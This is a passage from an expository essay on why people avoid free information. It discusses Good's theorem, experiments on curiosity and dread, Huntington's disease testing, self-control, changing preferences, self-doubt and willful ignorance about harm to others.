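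One experiment gave 498 people an easy or a hard test of recognising emotions in photographs. Each participant then saw two possible scores, one of which was real, and could find out which by doing a dull three-minute task for no pay. Most people who took the easy test saw two above-average scores, and most who took the hard test saw two below-average ones. In the easy group, 63.4 per cent started the task, compared with 50.0 per cent in the hard group. The prospect of better news therefore made people more willing to find out. But of those who could learn only how badly they had done, 46.4 per cent were still willing to do the task. The others were not refusing free information, since it would have taken them three minutes to get and had no obvious use.

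Curiosity also appeared when there was little to hope for or dread. In another experiment, people who had failed to solve a picture puzzle could click repeatedly to see the answer. Members of one group had usually lost a $2 bonus by missing only that puzzle, and they clicked 5.7 times on average. Members of the other group had usually missed other puzzles too, and they clicked 4.3 times. The answer could not help either group, because the bonus was already lost. Models based only on dread or optimism do not explain this interest, but curiosity alone does not explain why Eliaz and Schotter's participants almost stopped paying for information once they had chosen a box.

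In the attention model, surprise fades as people get used to the news, so learning the worst may hurt less over time. The earlier review by Golman and colleagues describes a study of bowel surgery patients by Smith and others (2009). Those who knew the operation was irreversible became happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed began slightly happier but became more miserable. The study did not let patients choose whether to be informed, but it suggests that continuing uncertainty can eventually feel worse than bad news.

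Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) instead let people choose their beliefs. In their model, optimism makes the present more pleasant, but people act on what they believe, so too much optimism leads to bad decisions. When the patient whose feelings fell in a straight line to −70 was realistic, she accepted the test because it raised her total from 53 to 67. If she can convince herself that she is healthy, her feeling rises to 0 and she goes without treatment, which is actually worth 70 on average. Her total is then 70, so she refuses a test that would force her to face the truth and leave her with 67. Chosen optimism can therefore produce avoidance even when feelings are not concave.

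The attention and optimism models predict different behaviour. An optimist should hold mistaken beliefs and act on them, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease seemed to do. Someone managing her attention may know the facts but prefer not to dwell on them. The attention model better fits investors who checked their balances again at the weekend after a rise in the market, since they had already seen the figures and had no belief left to protect.

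## Whether refusing free information is a mistake

The economist Joshua Tasoff, who ran the herpes experiment with Ananda Ganguly, has said that a person should never avoid information, because it cannot make a decision worse. Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure and distress people get from their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare. They see nothing inherently irrational in people ignoring news that they suspect will make them worse off.

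These views conflict less than they seem to, because Tasoff's view is about decisions and the other view is about everything that makes a life go well or badly. A teacher who never reads her student ratings may be happier for it and still teach worse than she could. That harms her students, just as avoiding an HIV test can harm a person's partners. So a refusal can be reasonable for the person who makes it and still harm other people.

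People also mean different things by "rational". Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, separates instrumental rationality (choosing the best means to one's ends), procedural rationality (reasoning correctly) and substantive rationality (having appropriate ends). Someone who declines the test for Huntington's disease to stay calm may have chosen the best means to that end and reasoned correctly. A critic could still say that she values calm too highly, for instance when she is deciding whether to have children. Good's theorem can't support this criticism of her ends, because the theorem takes a person's utilities as given.

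Hertwig and Engel defend ignorance more broadly. They hold that it can serve at least six functions:

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Regulating emotions and avoiding regret | A woman at risk of Huntington's disease declines the test |
| Preserving suspense and surprise | Expectant parents ask not to know their baby's sex |
| Improving performance | A nervous speaker does not watch a recording of her last talk |
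| Gaining a strategic advantage | A union leader avoids finding out whether members would accept the employer's first offer |
| Being impartial and fair | An orchestra listens to applicants from behind a screen |
| Managing a surplus of information | A shopper skips most of the reviews of a vacuum cleaner |

None of these refusals has to contradict the theorem. Reading reviews takes time, the employer reacts to what the union leader knows, and an orchestra that trusted its judges to disregard a player's sex would not need a screen. A refusal that serves a purpose can still be unwise, because ignorance may calm someone but do her more harm than good.

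### Hidden costs and the charge of emptiness

According to the standard defence of the theorem, learning has a hidden downside in the apparent exceptions. Wheeler describes this view in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: once we make the downside explicit, the person faces an ordinary trade-off between making a better choice and avoiding the downside. On this view, if knowing hurts, the information was not free, so refusing it is not a counterexample.

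The obvious objection, which worried Savage, is that we can always suppose such a downside. We can explain a patient's refusal of a test by saying that she dreads the result, and her acceptance by saying that she didn't dread it enough to refuse. The defence therefore needs downsides that we can measure separately from the refusal, or that predict other choices.

In the herpes experiment, a student who gave up $10 to avoid a result showed that avoiding it was worth at least that much to her. This only restates her refusal in dollars, but the students' other choices fit the same explanation. Golman and colleagues report that everyone who avoided the type 1 result also avoided the type 2 result, as we would expect if the worse news, type 2, is more painful to receive. This is weak evidence because only about five students paid to avoid the type 1 result, but the investment records cover many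 more people. Investors who looked selectively at their accounts in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, when the market was very different, so a person's past avoidance helps predict later avoidance.

A better test is to change the supposed cost of knowing without changing how useful the information is. Falk and Zimmermann (2016) studied people who could find out whether they were going to receive electric shocks. According to Golman and colleagues, participants were more inclined to avoid finding out when they could distract themselves with a quiz game. We would expect this if the cost of knowing depends on how much attention people pay to what they know.

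The dread model also rules out some behaviour, so it is testable. It cannot explain Eliaz and Spiegler's patient, who avoids accurate tests only when she expects bad news. If people do behave this way, the model is wrong about them.

The defence works where there is independent evidence that the information isn't free, and elsewhere it is a guess. Even where it works, it makes the theorem less useful as advice. Most of the important news about ourselves affects how we feel, so a rule about strictly free information gives little guidance on the choices people find hardest.

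Wheeler doesn't accept that every exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost, and his reasons don't depend on feelings. He describes a game, devised by Martin Osborne, in which a player earns 2 if neither she nor her opponent knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if only she knows it and her opponent is aware that she does. Many theorists accept exceptions of this kind but believe that the theorem still holds for a person deciding alone. Wheeler argues that it can fail in that case too, if the person's probabilities are imprecise.

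Suppose someone thinks that Germany's chance of winning the next football World Cup is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent, and she can't narrow it further. Somebody else tosses a fair coin out of her sight. She can either accept a bet or pay 50 cents to stay out of it. If she accepts, she wins €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany fails to win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise she loses €1. Before she sees the coin, her chance of winning the bet is exactly one half, whatever Germany's chances are. The bet is worth nothing on average, which is better than paying 50 cents, so she accepts it.

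If she sees heads, the events match only if Germany wins, so the chance of a match could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. The range is the same if she sees tails. Suppose she judges each option by its worst possible expected value. The bet is then worth 0.1 × €1 − 0.9 × €1 = −€0.80, so she pays 50 cents to get out of it. She can foresee this, so she would rather not see the coin.

Here nobody reacts to what she knows, and knowing how the coin landed doesn't upset her. The theorem fails because she does not maximise expected utility with a single probability for each event. Wheeler concludes that she can rationally decline to look. A critic could reply that her rule for choosing is at fault, because she knows that whichever way the coin lands, the rule will make her pay to escape a bet she now prefers.

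### Misjudging how knowing will feel

Even when knowing would really hurt, people may overestimate how much. The patient in the earlier example refused a test because she expected being certain she was ill to feel like −70. If it would really have felt like −60, her refusal followed from her forecast, but the forecast was wrong and left her slightly worse off. This is a stronger argument than Tasoff's for calling refusals mistakes, because it holds even if feelings count.

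Golman and colleagues believe that people's intuitions about information and anxiety are often wrong, and that suspecting the worst is often more distressing than knowing it. The best evidence for this comes from testing for Huntington's disease. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) reports a study that followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme. Laboratories could not yet test for the gene directly, so they traced nearby genetic markers through a family. The results could raise or lower a person's estimated risk, but sometimes gave no answer.

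Thirty-seven participants learned that their risk had increased, 58 learned that it had decreased, and 40 had no change in their risk estimate. All answered questionnaires about distress, depression and well-being before the test and at intervals over the following year. After 12 months, the people with increased risk were no worse off on these measures than before the test. Both they and the people with decreased risk were less depressed and had higher well-being than those with unchanged risk, whose well-being was below its starting level at every follow-up.

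Chance largely determined who received good or bad news, because a child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the gene. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that bad news did little lasting harm to those who sought it. But people who enter a testing programme may do so because they expect to cope, and they may be right. In the study by Oster and colleagues, only about one person in twenty took the test before showing signs of the disease. The others may have been right to think that they would cope badly.

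The comparison with the 40 people whose risk did not change is also hard to interpret. Those who had hoped for an answer may have been disappointed not to get one, which would not happen to someone who never wanted the test. Many untested people are also optimistic about their chances, so they may not feel the anxious uncertainty that a test would relieve. A better study would ask people who do not want the result how they expect it to make them feel, then compare their answers with the feelings of those who later learn it.

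Smith and others found that bowel surgery patients whose operation was permanent ended up happier than those who might have it reversed, but their study has similar limits. It did not examine avoidance, and the two groups' medical conditions may have differed. All of the patients also already had something to adapt to, whereas a healthy person who declines a genetic test may be able to forget about it for years.

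It is therefore plausible that some people refuse tests because they overestimate how bad the news would feel, but these studies don't show how many do.

### Refusals that do not depend on fear

People can also have reason to refuse information when they expect to misuse it. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) modelled ignorance as a form of self-control. Golman and colleagues illustrate the idea with nonsmokers who overestimate the dangers of smoking and avoid the facts, because they might be tempted to start if they learned the risks were lower.

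Suppose smoking would give a woman pleasure worth 10 and do her later harm worth either 16 or 44, which she considers equally likely. Thinking about it calmly today, she would not smoke in either case. But she knows that when someone offers her a cigarette, she will count future harm at half its size. If she remains ignorant, she will compare 10 with 15, half the average harm, and refuse. If she has learned that the harm is 16, she will compare 10 with 8 and smoke, which by her present values is a loss of 6. This has a one-in-two chance of happening, so learning the facts leaves her worse off by 3 on average.

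Good's theorem assumes that she will respond to what she learns by choosing the act she now considers best given that information, and this assumption fails. Her refusal is not irrational, because she has correctly foreseen a choice that she does not want to make, and any irrationality belongs to her later self. Ignorance can support good reasoning when it keeps out something that would interfere with it. Kornhauser makes a similar point about Odysseus, who could safely pass the Sirens by filling his ears with wax.

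An experiment by Woolley and Risen (2015), which Golman and colleagues describe, suggests that people do use ignorance in this way. Museum visitors could accept a free bet, paying up to $25 if they won, on a student's grade. When the bet was on the student doing badly, 57.8 per cent chose not to find out how much it would pay, compared with 42.9 per cent when it was on the student doing well. They seem to have wanted to avoid the temptation to bet against the student.

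But ignorance can also help people give in to temptation. When Woolley and Risen asked participants to imagine being offered a slice of cake, 62.7 per cent did not want to know how many calories it contained, and these people were more likely to order it. The researchers then showed everyone a calorie count, and a high number put people off whether or not they had wanted to see it. Whether avoiding the number was a mistake depends on whether people would prefer, after thinking it over, to eat the cake or go without.

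### Preferences that change along the way

Wakker (1988) showed that people whose preferences violate expected utility can have a reason to refuse free information. Golman and colleagues give the example of a gambler who bets on his baseball team to win two games in a row. The team has a 25 per cent chance of winning the first game and an 80 per cent chance of winning the second. The gambler can take $3,000 if the team wins the first game, or leave the money on the team and receive $4,000 if it wins both.

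In advance, a bettor prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, so he plans to leave his money on a team for its second game if it wins the first. But if he learned that the team had won the first game, he would prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the second pair of chances is the first pair multiplied by four. To keep to his plan, he avoids hearing the result of the first game until betting on the second has closed.

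According to Neth, Wakker took this aversion to information as a sign that such preferences are irrational. Neth objects that such arguments rely on the premise that a rational person always accepts free information. If people who maximise expected utility must sometimes refuse it too, a refusal alone cannot show that the gambler is irrational. A critic would need another reason, such as the gambler's expectation that he will abandon his own plan if he hears good news.

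### Doubting one's own judgement

Neth's case against that assumption concerns Ann, who is about to see the first of two tosses of a possibly biased coin and can then bet on the second. Whichever way the first toss lands, the chance that the second matches it is two thirds. A bet that wins $1 if they match and loses $1 if they don't is therefore worth a third of a dollar on average. Without seeing the first toss, she can do no better than zero on average.

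But Ann suspects that she might overreact and become so confident of a repeat that she takes a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. That bet is worth −$2 by her present probabilities. If there is more than a one in seven chance that she will overreact, she is better off not looking.

Ann is not certain that she will update by conditionalization, so one of the theorem's conditions fails. Her doubt can be reasonable if she has seen people like her make this kind of error, even if she always updates correctly herself. Her refusal is then rational, and Neth argues that looking would be irrational. The same reasoning could apply to a patient whose blood marker has risen but is still in the normal range. If she is likely to read a trend into a random change and ask for needless tests, she may be better off not knowing. Neth finds this kind of self-doubt a plausible explanation for many real refusals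 but admits that there is no conclusive argument for preferring it to other explanations, such as fear of bad news.

### Not wanting to know about harm to others

Golman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one situation, taking the $6 left another person with $1 instead of $5. In the other, taking it was better for both people. Participants could find out privately and for free which situation they were in, but only 56 per cent did. Participants took the $6 more often than in a version where everyone saw the other person's payment.

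A completely selfish participant would take the $6 in either situation, so she has no use for the information. It matters to someone who would feel guilty about taking money if she knew it came at another person's expense. Suppose this guilt would be as bad for her as losing $3, but she would feel none if she did not know. If she looks and finds that the $6 would hurt the other person, she takes $5, and otherwise she takes $6. If the two situations are equally likely, she gets $5.50 on average if she looks and $6 if she does not.

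As with medical dread, this case violates the condition that the value of an outcome does not depend on what she knows. Again, the refusal is not the only evidence that knowing can make people worse off. Golman and colleagues report that Grossman and van der Weele predicted, and found evidence, that more people would look at the information after choosing than before, and that those who chose selfishly in ignorance would pay to remain ignorant. They explain the behaviour by self-image, since a selfish choice made in ignorance is a weaker sign of selfishness than one made knowingly.

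Whether such a person is irrational depends on what she wants. If she mainly wants a clear conscience, not looking is an effective way to keep it, but if she really wants the other person to do well, not looking defeats her aim. It may also be morally wrong, whether or not it is irrational.

Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, discuss whether we should treat willful ignorance like ordinary ignorance when we assign blame. Some philosophers and legal theorists hold that a person who chose not to know is as guilty as one who knew, but only if she would have acted the same way with the knowledge. By that test, the participant in the example is less guilty than someone who knowingly takes the $6, because she would have taken $5 if she had looked, even though that is why she avoided looking.
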